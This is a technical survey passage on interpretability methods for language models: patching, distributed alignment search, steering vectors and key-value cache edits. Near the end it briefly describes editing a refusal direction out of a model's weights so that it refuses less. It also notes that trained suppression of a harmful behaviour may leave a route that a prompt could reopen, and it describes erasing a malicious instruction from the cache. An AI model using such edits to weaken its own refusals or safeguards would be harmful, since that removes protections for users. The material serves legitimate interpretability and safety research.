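He suggests treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. In the example, this gives (0, 1) / 1, which is correct. But if the donor state is (2, 0), the true output is (1, 0). The ordinary estimate gives this result, while the constant divisor gives (2, 0). Kramár and colleagues analysed this simplified case and found that a constant divisor helps when the two states have the same length, and usually helps when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees, but often hurts when the states are close together. They did not test the method on a real model.

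A whole state also contains many pieces of information that later layers combine, and a gradient estimate can miss the effect of changing them together. If the metric is the product of two coordinates and a patch moves both from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1. The estimate is 0, because changing either coordinate alone from the starting point has no effect and both gradients are therefore 0. This is the AND case from activation patching, except that actually patching the whole state gives the correct effect because it changes both coordinates together.

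Researchers seldom need estimates for whole states, since there are far fewer of them than heads or neurons. The 32-block model with a 12-token prompt has 384 states to patch. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens, it has 262,144. For prompts that long, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching fixed groups of states together and splitting only the groups that have a large effect.

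## Changing part of a hidden state: directions, averages and differences

Copying a donor's whole hidden state into another run transfers every property that differs between the two texts at that position. To test a single property, such as which of two names came first, a researcher can replace only the part of the state that carries it. That part is hard to find because a property may not correspond to single coordinates.

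### Swapping along one direction

Let h_r be the receiving state, h_d the donor state and u a vector of length 1. The one-direction interchange is

h′ = h_r + (u · (h_d − h_r)) u

The dot product measures how far apart the two states are along u, and the formula moves the receiving state by that distance. The new state has the donor's value along u and keeps the receiving state's values along every perpendicular direction. The formula for swapping k directions is h_r + U Uᵀ(h_d − h_r), where the columns of the matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors. When k equals the state's dimension d, this replaces the whole state.

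If h_r = (1, 2), h_d = (5, 4) and u = (1, 1)/√2, the states differ by (4, 2). The interchange adds the part of this difference along u, which is (3, 3), to h_r and gives (4, 5). The second coordinate is now larger than in either original state, so swapping part of a state can create a combination of values that neither text produces.

### Learning the direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example of why swapping coordinates can fail. Their network decides whether two inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Its hidden state is

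x₁ (0.94, 0.34) + x₂ (−0.34, 0.94)

and it answers yes if the two hidden numbers add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the receiving input is (0, 1) and the donor input is (1, 1). If the first hidden number stood for the first input, swapping it should change the answer to yes. It raises the sum from 0.60 to only 1.54, so the answer stays no. An interchange along (0.94, 0.34) raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer becomes yes.

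Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent:

1. Write down an algorithm for the task with an intermediate variable, such as "the repeated name came first".
2. Choose pairs of receiving and donor inputs. For each pair, work out what the algorithm would output on the receiving input if the variable had its value from the donor input.
3. Rotate both hidden states with a matrix, swap the first k coordinates, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
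4. Adjust the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

With k = 1, this amounts to learning u. The researcher chooses the layer, the position and k in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the choice of k with learned masks between 0 and 1, which set how much of each rotated coordinate comes from the donor.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. The score is interpreted using the theory of causal abstraction, in which an algorithm correctly describes a network if intervening on the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. A score of 100% means the network and the algorithm agreed on every swap tested.

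Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and no for (A, B, C, C). DAS found subspaces in the first layer that represented "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" with 100% accuracy. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

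DAS also scored 100% on BERT, for an algorithm that first works out whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But when Geiger and colleagues searched inside the entailment subspace, they found a smaller one that represented the identity of a word with 97 to 98% accuracy. The entailment subspace apparently stored the identities of the two words rather than whether one entails the other. In the equality network, the same kind of search scored about 51%, so that subspace seemed to represent the relation itself. A perfect score therefore doesn't always show whether the network has already computed the variable or only stored what it needs to compute it. These scores are also the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they don't measure how well the subspaces generalise.

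### Directions that open an unused route

A one-direction interchange changes the output only if the two states differ along u and the output responds to changes along u. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that u can get these two properties from different components. The component they call disconnected differs between the texts but can't affect the output, while the one they call dormant could affect the output but has the same value in both texts.

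Their example is a network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is x. The first number is disconnected and the second is dormant. Let the receiving input be 1 and the donor input 5. An interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the receiving state:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the network had read the donor input, even though the third number, which normally carries the input to the output, is still 1. This happens because the difference in the first number has switched on the second.

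Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small using pairs of indirect-object prompts with the names in opposite orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". The right answer to both is "Mary". The name movers use a signal about where the repeated name appeared, so transferring only that signal should make the model answer "John". The researchers trained one direction on the neurons of an MLP outside the known circuit and another on the hidden state after the same layer, both at the last token. A 100% drop in the logit difference means the two names have equal logits.

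| Replaced with the donor's values | Drop in logit difference | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

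The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in the space spanned by those directions. Replacing all the neurons' activations made the model slightly more confident in the right name, so the MLP doesn't normally transmit the signal. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

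The direction in the hidden state passed both checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Random vectors of this width typically have a similarity of about 0.03.

The same problem may explain why researchers can change what a model recalls about a subject by editing the weights of one MLP, even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a fact edit is close to an intervention along a single direction that has a disconnected component. When they removed that component, the intervention almost completely stopped working.

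### The reply, and what the toy network can settle

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that the states real inputs produce usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction can have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues support this with the toy network. Everyone agrees that its third number carries the input, so (0, 0, 1) should be a good direction. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They report that an interchange along this part gives an output of 1.8, far short of 5, so the good direction counts as an illusion under the test.

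However, they put (0, 0.4, 0.2) into the interchange formula without scaling it to length 1. With the unit vector (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the direction passes. Scaling therefore removes the shortfall, although a footnote in the reply states that it would make the shortfall larger. The original example still doesn't work, because the output depends on only one direction, and the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same readable part and also passes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden state can exchange the roles of the two directions. Only experiments on real models can decide the matter.

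Wu and colleagues got almost the same accuracies on GPT-2, 70% in the hidden state and 4% in the MLP neurons. They read 4% as a failure to find anything, and object to measuring the drop in the logit difference as a percentage, because an unimportant change can produce a large percentage when the two names are nearly tied. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%. But the prompts in this experiment have an average logit difference of about 3.5, so a drop of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits, which is large for a single component.

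Their objection to Makelov and colleagues' experiments on facts is stronger. Those experiments used a separate trained direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. A direction trained on one pair only has to produce one known answer, so it needn't represent anything general about locations.

Both sides agree that replacing the whole MLP has almost no effect. They disagree about whether a direction that has an effect only when it is changed without the rest of its state is a discovery about the model. Such a direction does show what the later layers can respond to. But the whole-MLP result is the relevant one for describing what the model does on ordinary text, where this MLP contributes almost nothing.

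### Removing the limits on the map

DAS usually rotates the hidden state, but causal abstraction allows any invertible map. A researcher could transform the state with an invertible neural network, replace some of the transformed numbers, and apply the inverse. This would find variables that the model encodes nonlinearly.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, almost any network can be matched perfectly to almost any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs give different hidden states and that the later layers can reach every output from some hidden state. Roughly, the map can then recover the input from the hidden state and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the swap, the inverse map can return a hidden state that makes the network give the required output, so the map performs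 the computation that the experiment was meant to find in the network.

In practice, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on the indirect-object task even in language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. However, later training snapshots needed less complex maps for a perfect score.

Restricting the map to a rotation rules out these extreme cases, but it assumes that models store variables in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

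### When one direction does more than the whole state

In Makelov and colleagues' table, even the direction that passed their checks has a larger effect than the whole hidden state, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can do more than the whole. Write Δ for h_d − h_r and g for the gradient of the output with respect to the state. With the same approximation as in attribution patching, the effects are

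whole state: g · Δ

one direction: (g · u)(u · Δ)

The separate effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to g · Δ. One direction's effect can therefore exceed this total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

An attention score is the clearest case. Let a be the gradient of a head's score with respect to the state at the position it might attend to. Suppose a = (1, 0) and the two runs' states at that position differ by Δ = (0, 2). The score then depends only on the first coordinate, while the runs differ only in the second.

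| Patch | Change in the state | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

Patching the whole state can't affect the score. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 can, because it changes the first coordinate, where the two runs agreed, by half of their difference in the second. This is Makelov and colleagues' mechanism again, with the second coordinate disconnected and the first dormant.

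The largest change that any single direction can produce is

½ (a · Δ + |a| |Δ|)

which here is ½ (0 + 2) = 1. In a real model |a| |Δ| can be much larger. To raise an attention weight from 1% to 50%, the score has to rise by log 99, or about 4.6. Some direction can do this whenever |a| |Δ| is at least 9.2, even if the head reads none of the difference between the two runs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested directions trained by DAS on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the final hidden state at the last position, where patching the whole state exactly reproduces the donor's output. Directions trained with the usual cross-entropy loss changed the output more than this patch did in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Their median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the full difference between the two runs, depending on the model.

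The loss explains most of this excess. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the donor's answer becomes more probable, even after the output has moved as far as the donor's own state would move it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead penalised the squared distance from the full difference, the effects differed from it by a median of 3%. But matching the size doesn't prove that the new direction is the one the model uses, because many directions can have the same effect.

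They then compared patching the learned direction with patching the whole state at 18,221 combinations of layer and position in six models with up to about a billion parameters. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, they patched at the verb after layer 10 in reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Patching the whole state moved the answer 9% of the way to the donor's, and patching the learned direction moved it 86%.

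At 4,300 places, patching a learned direction had a detectable effect toward the donor, but patching the whole state did not, even when it was patched along with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the full difference. Freezing the attention weights of later layers removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching, so redirected attention accounts for much of the excess.

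The problem also occurs in larger models. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B, the effect of the learned direction at the final state, as a multiple of the full difference, grew by a median of 9%. The largest possible effect of any single direction grew by 18%. Inside the network, results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were similar to those for the small models, but each of the four was tested on only three grammar tasks.

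Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-state effect next to that of any learned direction. Measuring the whole-state effect takes only a few extra forward passes and no training. If a direction has a larger effect than the whole state does, that isn't evidence that it isolates a variable more cleanly. The larger effect doesn't by itself make the direction wrong either, as the one in GPT-2's hidden state shows.

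### Averages as replacement values

A replacement value can also come from many texts at once. Mean ablation replaces a component's output, or a whole state, with its average over N reference texts:

h′ = h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N

Zero is often an unusual value for an activation. If one coordinate of an MLP's output is always between 9 and 11, later layers may depend on it being about 10. Setting the coordinate to zero removes this constant as well as the variation around it, while setting it to its average, about 10, removes only the variation. A program can compute the average over many texts by keeping a running average and discarding each text's cache after adding it, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of texts.

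The texts used to compute the average determine what information the ablation removes. Averaging over indirect-object sentences with three different names keeps information about their shared wording but removes information about which name repeats. Averaging over random web text would remove both kinds of information. If the sentences have the same layout, computing a separate average for each position also keeps information about word order that a single average over all positions would erase.

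An average can be a value that the model never normally produces. For example, if a coordinate is always +1 or −1 and averages 0, later layers may respond to the 0 in ways they never otherwise do. Replacing the value with one from a randomly chosen reference text avoids this problem for a single coordinate, but requires more runs.

Attention weights are easier to average. Each row of weights sums to one, so averaging rows from texts of the same length gives another valid row. Setting the weights to zero would instead make the head output zero.

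To ablate a single direction, use the average state as the donor in the interchange formula:

h′ = h + (u · (h̄ − h)) u

This gives every text the same value along u. Many papers instead use h − (u · h)u, which sets that value to zero. The difference matters if the average along u is far from zero. For example, if nearly every state has a value of about 10 along u, setting it to zero subtracts about 10u from all of them. This is mainly a uniform shift, which could change the model's behaviour even if the model didn't use the variation along u.

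### Steering vectors

A steering vector is usually a difference between two averages. A researcher collects hidden states from one layer for two sets of texts, A and B, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The vector and the intervention are

v = h̄_A − h̄_B

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, adding v to the B states moves their average exactly onto the average of the A states. This is also the average change from an interchange along v with donors from A and receivers from B. At α = 5, the shift is five times the typical difference between the two sets.

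Steering adds the same vector to a state whatever value the state already has, while an interchange replaces that value. Suppose the A states average 3 along some direction and the B states average −1. Adding v, the difference between the two averages, moves a typical B state from −1 to 3, but moves a typical A state from 3 to 7. An interchange with a typical A donor gives 3 in both cases.

The vector v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the refused requests are also longer, v includes a component for length. Using pairs of texts that differ in only one respect reduces this problem.

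A difference of averages is computed without training on the model's output, so it is less likely to work through an unused route. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used such differences as directions for interchanges, the effects were close to those of whole-state patching, except on the indirect-object task. They didn't test adding the vectors, so their results don't show that steering with a large α avoids the problem equally well.

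### Choosing the layer and the scale

The choice of layer matters because near the input the two sets may not yet differ in a useful way, and near the output few layers remain to act on the change. Researchers usually compute a vector for each layer, try several values of α, and measure the effect on texts that didn't contribute to the averages. Trying 10 values of α at each of 32 layers gives 320 results to choose from, so the final effect should be measured on texts used neither for the averages nor for this choice.

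A value of α means little without the lengths of v and h. The hidden state usually gets longer with depth, so the same addition makes a smaller relative change in a later layer. Normalisation then limits what a large α can do. Suppose h has length 10 and v has length 2 and is perpendicular to h. The angle between h and h + αv is

| α | Length of αv | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11° |
| 5 | 10 | 45° |
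| 50 | 100 | 84° |

At α = 50, the next layer receives something close to v alone, whatever the text was. The model may then seem strongly steered because it can barely use its prompt. Loss on unrelated text, or accuracy on an unrelated task, shows how much else the intervention has damaged.

### What a random direction controls for

The simplest control, used in the graph-learning study, is to add a random vector of the same length as v at the same layer and positions. This tests whether the effect depends on v's direction. Several random vectors are better than one, because the spread of their results shows how unusual the result for v is.

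In an interchange, a fair random control should change the state by the same length as the direction being tested. Swapping the component along a random unit vector usually makes too small a change. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, that component is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the length of the difference between the two states. Most useful directions change the state far more, so the control would appear to have little effect simply because its change was smaller.

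Random vectors are still a weak comparison because most point in directions along which real states hardly vary. The study's other control, a vector computed from shuffled labels, reflects how states vary, but it tends to be short, so the researcher should rescale it to the length of v.

Neither control is sufficient for a direction optimised by gradient descent, because one random vector is a poor comparison for the best result of a long search. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran the whole DAS search on random networks that performed at chance. The search achieved nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was much larger than the input, because there was more random structure to search. This control applies to a whole network, whereas comparing the direction with a whole-state patch tests the particular layer and position where the researcher found it.

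### Why steering isn't evidence of normal use

The toy network shows that steering can change the output through a hidden number that plays no part in ordinary computation. Its second hidden number is always 0, so it carries no information about the input, yet adding 2 to it raises the output by 4. A researcher who tested only the addition would find a strong, reliable effect proportional to α.

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a direction. To find out whether the model normally uses that direction, a researcher also has to test whether the state's value along it changes with the relevant property of the text, and whether removing this variation changes the model's behaviour. If patching the whole state at the same layer and position also has the predicted effect, that is evidence that the information normally passes through there.

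Arditi and colleagues (2024), cited by Tanyel and Ayvaz, found that editing a single direction out of a model's weights makes it refuse less often. This is better evidence that the model normally uses the direction than adding the direction would be, because it removes something from the model's own states. But part of the effect may come from shifting all the states by the same amount, which mean ablation would avoid.

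In a 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores while steering refusal, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. The added vector therefore acted mostly through what heads copied and what MLPs computed, not by changing where heads attended. Without the added vector, the model's own decision to refuse could still depend on where its heads attend.

The difference matters when a developer trains a direction to suppress a harmful behaviour, because training may find a route that the model doesn't normally use for that behaviour. The behaviour would then disappear in tests, but the model's usual way of producing it would remain, and a prompt that weakened the added route could bring it back. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the possibility that such edits leave the original route intact, but they haven't tested it.

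## Intervening on stored keys and values during text generation

Most patching experiments measure an intervention's effect in a single forward pass. When a model generates a longer answer, it runs one pass over the prompt and then a short pass for each new token, so the effect also depends on when the intervention happens.

### When a patch takes effect

The pass over the prompt, often called prefill, stores the keys and values of all prompt tokens in the key-value cache. After that, only the newest token goes through the blocks. At every layer, each head computes a new row of attention weights from the stored keys and uses it to combine the stored values. The hidden states of earlier tokens are not used again.

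A patched hidden state at an earlier position can therefore affect later tokens only through keys and values that the model computes after the patch. Block l+1 computes its keys and values from h(l), so patching h(5) during prefill changes that position's cache entries from block 6 on and leaves its entries for blocks 1 to 5 unchanged.

Suppose the prompt has two tokens, A and B. During prefill, the model processes both, stores their keys and values, and uses B's final state to choose a third token, C. In the next pass, the model processes C using the stored keys and values of A and B, then uses C's final state to choose a fourth token. The table shows the possible effects of different changes to A.

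| Change to A | Time | Choice of C | Choice of the token after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch h(5) | During prefill | Can change | Can change |
| Overwrite a saved copy of h(5) | After prefill | No effect | No effect |
| Edit A's stored keys and values | After prefill | No effect | Can change, but B's entries still reflect the old A |
| Patch h(5) and rerun A and B | After prefill | Can change if the model chooses C again | Can change |

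A hook that patches "the last position" can also cause errors if it stays attached during generation, because it patches the last prompt token once and then every new token.

### Masking, zeroing and replacing a stored span

An experimenter can hide a stored span of tokens from later queries, set its keys or values to zero, or replace its keys and values with those from a donor run. These edits have different effects on a head's output. For example, suppose three stored tokens have values 10, 4 and 2 (one number each), a new query scores them 2, 1 and 0, and the new token doesn't attend to itself. The edits change only the first stored token, and its replacement from the donor run has a score of 1 and a value of 6.

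| Edit to the first token | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 7.81 |
| Mask it | 0, 0.73, 0.27 | 3.46 |
| Zero its key | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 4.85 |
| Zero its value | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.16 |
| Zero both | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 2.73 |
| Replace both from the donor | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 4.53 |

Zeroing a token's key sets its attention score to zero, which doesn't hide the token and can even raise its attention weight. If the first token's score had been −2, its weight would have risen from 0.04 to 0.21. Zeroing a token's value leaves its weight unchanged but removes its contribution to the head's output, so the output shrinks. Masking a token applies attention knockout to every later query and scales up the remaining weights.

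*Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested zeroing keys, values or both in nine models whose context contained an outdated fact. None of the three edits strengthened the preference for the new answer in every model without harming choices about other facts.

All these edits also leave the entries of later tokens untouched, and the model computed those entries while the original span was visible.

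### Why a replaced entry may not change the answer

In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) used prompts that contained a rule, such as cancelling an order only if its status is pending, followed by the order's status. After prefill, Li replaced the keys and values at the status tokens with those for a different status. The text before the status was the same, so these are the entries a donor run would have stored.

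On a scale where 0 is the old decision and 1 is the decision for the new status, this edit scored −0.028 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.005 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.137 in Mistral 7B. The Mistral score is small, but too high to fit the paper's claim that the field's own entries drive less than 1% of the decision. Recomputing everything after the status necessarily scored 1.0, because the cache is then the one for the new prompt.

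The later tokens therefore already held the information needed for the decision. Copying the entries of the eight most influential later positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the change in Qwen3 and Llama models, compared with at most 0.035 for eight random positions. The contrast was weaker in the replication on Gemma and Mistral, at 0.95 versus 0.48.

Li concludes that these positions store the decision itself. As evidence, Li kept the status fixed and changed one word of the rule so that the right action flipped. Copying the later entries carried over the whole change, while copying the changed word's own entries carried over almost none of it. The later tokens therefore cannot hold only a copy of the status, but they could still hold the altered rule, with the last token combining the rule and the status.

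In Qwen3-8B, replacing only the status entries scored 0.00 when the model answered directly and 1.00 when it reasoned in writing first. The model computes the states of the new reasoning tokens from the edited entries, and it can use those states when it produces the final answer. Li found that the effect of written reasoning depends strongly on the model.

In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for text that someone wants to erase after prefill, such as a malicious instruction. A new token can attend to the erased span's own entries or to later entries that the span has influenced, and deleting the span's entries prevents only the first. They instead train a small adapter to write new keys and values into the erased positions, aiming to match the model's output on the text without the span.

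The method was tested on long texts containing two different numbers for the same keyword, one of which had to be erased. It gave nearly perfect answers for contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. On unseen question-answering and tool-selection tasks, it did better than the other shortcuts but worse than full recomputation, which took 2.9 to 10.7 times as long. Later entries influenced by the erased text remain in the cache, and the trained entries compensate for them, so good answers aren't evidence that the information has gone.

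### What survives after the original positions are hidden

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens when a fact in the context changes. In their first task, one record gives a quantity, such as a duration of 12 hours, and a later record replaces the number with 18 but refers to the earlier unit. They ran eight models on 60 such updates. After prefill, they masked the old record during the question and the whole answer. As a control, they masked the same number of tokens in a neutral note. They also masked only the old number.

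Masking the whole record strengthened the preference for the new answer over the old one in all eight models, by 7 to 23 nats (natural-log units) relative to the control. But six models gave fewer complete answers than they did with nothing masked. Some left out the unit, and the two Gemma models usually failed to stop writing. With only the number masked, every model answered all 60 questions completely.

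The two measures disagree because the preference is a difference of log probabilities. In seven of the eight models, the mask lowered the log probability of the right answer, but lowered that of the old answer even more. Someone who measured only the difference would have counted these runs as successes.

Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models that kept all or nearly all their answers, mixes ordinary attention with linear attention. The mask covered only the ordinary attention layers. The linear-attention state already contained information from the old record, which may be why the unit remained available.

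The second task separates the old record's own entries from the information later tokens drew from it. Zhou and colleagues used 600 cases with chains of facts. In their example, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The current question is who employs the creator now (Pixar), and the historical question is who employed the creator according to the earlier records (Dark Horse Comics).

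Two conditions each combined masking the old record with one further change. The "rebuilt" condition recomputed all later states with the record hidden and kept every token at its position. The "compacted" condition deleted the masked entries and moved the later entries up to close the gap, leaving their contents unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the historical questions.

| Model | Nothing masked | Record masked | Masked and rebuilt | Masked and compacted |
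|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Masking the record lowered the score by 6 to 15 points, and rebuilding the later states lowered it by another 20 to 41. The second drop reflects the old information that survived in later tokens. Those tokens had attended to the record during prefill, so their keys and values still linked Abe Sapien to Mignola after the record was masked. Compaction made almost no difference, so the shift in position wasn't the cause.

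In 520 of the 600 cases, the name of the historical answer was still in the visible text, so the later states only had to supply the missing link, not the whole answer. On questions that the models got wrong without any history, masking still had an advantage over deleting the record and recomputing, so prior knowledge doesn't explain that advantage.

The surviving information also interfered with answers to current questions. Rebuilding raised accuracy on these questions from 86.3% to 93.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 84.2% to 95.7% in Qwen3-32B. The gain in Llama, from 66.3% to 69.7%, was within the margin of error. A masked record therefore remains partly available, so an experimenter who masks a span after prefill can't treat the result as the model's behaviour without that span.

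### Reusing the cache to save computation

Because of the causal mask, adding or changing text at the end can't alter the cache entries of earlier tokens, so those entries are safe to reuse. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, checked this by giving two 8-billion-parameter models the same passages either as part of the prompt or as a cache computed in advance. The answers were identical on all 700 questions. When the cached passages lacked the models' usual prompt formatting, accuracy fell by about 6 points, so the cached and uncached runs must use exactly the same tokens.

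The same shortcut can speed up causal experiments. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched for attention heads that affect how Pythia-410M responds to counts. Each prompt contained a total of 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As. They measured how the logit difference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. To score a set of heads, they zeroed the heads' outputs at the last position and, in separate runs, replaced them with averages from prompts with the other count.

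The search tries hundreds of head sets on each prompt. Because every intervention is at the last position, the keys and values before it are the same in every run. The search stores these once and recomputes only a stretch of at most 64 tokens at the end. With a prompt of 300 tokens, 500 head sets and a recomputed stretch of 8 tokens, it passes 300 + 500 × 8 = 4,300 tokens through the blocks instead of 150,000.

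Each run needs its own copy of the cache, or one run's new entries will end up in the next. Rounding can also differ between cached and full runs. Li and colleagues compared the two on sample prompts, accepted errors of up to 0.002 in the logit difference, and switched to full runs where the error was larger. These checks matter most when the two counts barely change the logit difference, because normalising the score then magnifies any error.

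The shortcut is invalid for a change at an earlier position p. Every token after p may read the changed state, so the experimenter can reuse only the entries before p and must recompute the rest. Keeping the old entries after p would omit the effects that pass through the tokens in between and leave only the effect of what the last token reads directly from p. This direct effect can be useful to measure, and Darade and Thorat isolated it on purpose in their number-base task, but it isn't the total effect. Li and colleagues also don't use the shortcut when they test the selected heads at the symbol positions, where ablating the heads removed at most 6% of the count effect.

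Ablating the selected sets of 1 to 12 heads at the last position removed 66 to 92% of the count effect, depending on the order of the symbols. Li and colleagues tested whether such heads matter for ordinary language, using prompts that gave 16 short reports, each supporting one of two states of an item, and asked which state had more support. Ablating eight heads chosen using the symbol prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports and 0.8 for random heads from the same layers.

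The heads chosen on symbols were those that affected "yes" and "no", which are also the answers in the language task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these heads may therefore help produce the answer rather than process the evidence.

### Moving entries to another position

A stored entry also depends on its token's position. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query and a key then depends on the distance between their positions. To move a key from position a to position b, the experimenter must rotate each pair by its angle for b − a. Values aren't rotated, so they need no correction.

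Keys stored at different positions can't simply be added or subtracted, because each has been rotated by an angle that depends on its position. Suppose two keys have the same content, and one pair of coordinates in each is (1, 0) before rotation. If the rotation angles are 0 and 90 degrees, the stored pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference is (1, −1) even though the content is the same.

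Rotating a stored key corrects its position, but the key still reflects the context its token attended to when the model computed it. Pustovit joined two separately computed caches without correcting their positions, and accuracy on questions that need both passages fell from 84.0% to 78.0%. Computing the second cache after loading the first gave 84.5%. Pustovit attributes the loss to the positions, but the second method also lets the second passage attend to the first. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 6-point loss comes from the positions and how much from the missing attention between passages.

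GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so no rotation can correct a cached entry after it is moved to a new position. The position information has passed through every earlier block and mixed with the content, and it affects the values as well as the keys.

### Steering with one edit to the cache

Ordinary steering adds a vector to the hidden state of each new token as the model generates it. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, instead edit the cache once, after prefill. They collect keys and values at the last token of prompts whose worked examples include reasoning steps, and of matching prompts whose examples give only the answers. The average differences, S_K and S_V, are the steering vectors for each layer. The edit at one position of a new prompt is

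K′ = K + c_K S_K

V′ = V + c_V S_V

Editing the cached keys and values of the last prompt token would come too late to affect the first generated token, as the timeline for A, B and C shows. The intervention therefore adds a neutral token, such as a line break, after the edited position. The model processes this token using the edited cache and then generates its first token.

The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions. The reasoning prompt was "Let's think step by step".

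| Task | No steering | Reasoning prompt | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 83.1% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.3% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 73.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 80.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |

Across six models and these four tasks, cache steering beat no steering in 20 of 24 combinations, but it beat the reasoning prompt in only 13. Many differences were small, and the steering strengths were chosen by a search for each model and task. The effect on answer length was much clearer. Llama 3.1 8B's average answer grew from 156 tokens to 297 with cache steering, but only to 175 with the reasoning prompt. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while ordinary steering took about 15.

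Belitsky and colleagues argue that a single edit avoids the build-up that makes ordinary steering unstable. This is true at the edited position, since changing its value in block 5 doesn't alter its stored value in block 6. But every new token attends to the edited entries at every layer, and its own altered keys and values then enter the cache, so the effect can still build up through the new tokens.

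In Llama 3.2 1B, changing the key strength c_K between 0 and 0.4 made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that most of the effect came from editing the values. Pustovit found a sharper contrast when steering models towards more careful code. At a strength of 1.0, only 27% of the outputs were valid code when both keys and values were edited, compared with all of them when only the values were edited.

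Editing only the values raised Qwen3-8B's average score for defensive coding from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9 at a strength of 2. At a strength of 3, the score fell to 0.40, and only 20% of the outputs were still valid. The model scored 3.67 when the code examples were put in the prompt as text. Editing the middle third of the layers gave the same score as editing all of them, while editing only the last third had almost no effect. These scores come from 15 coding tasks.

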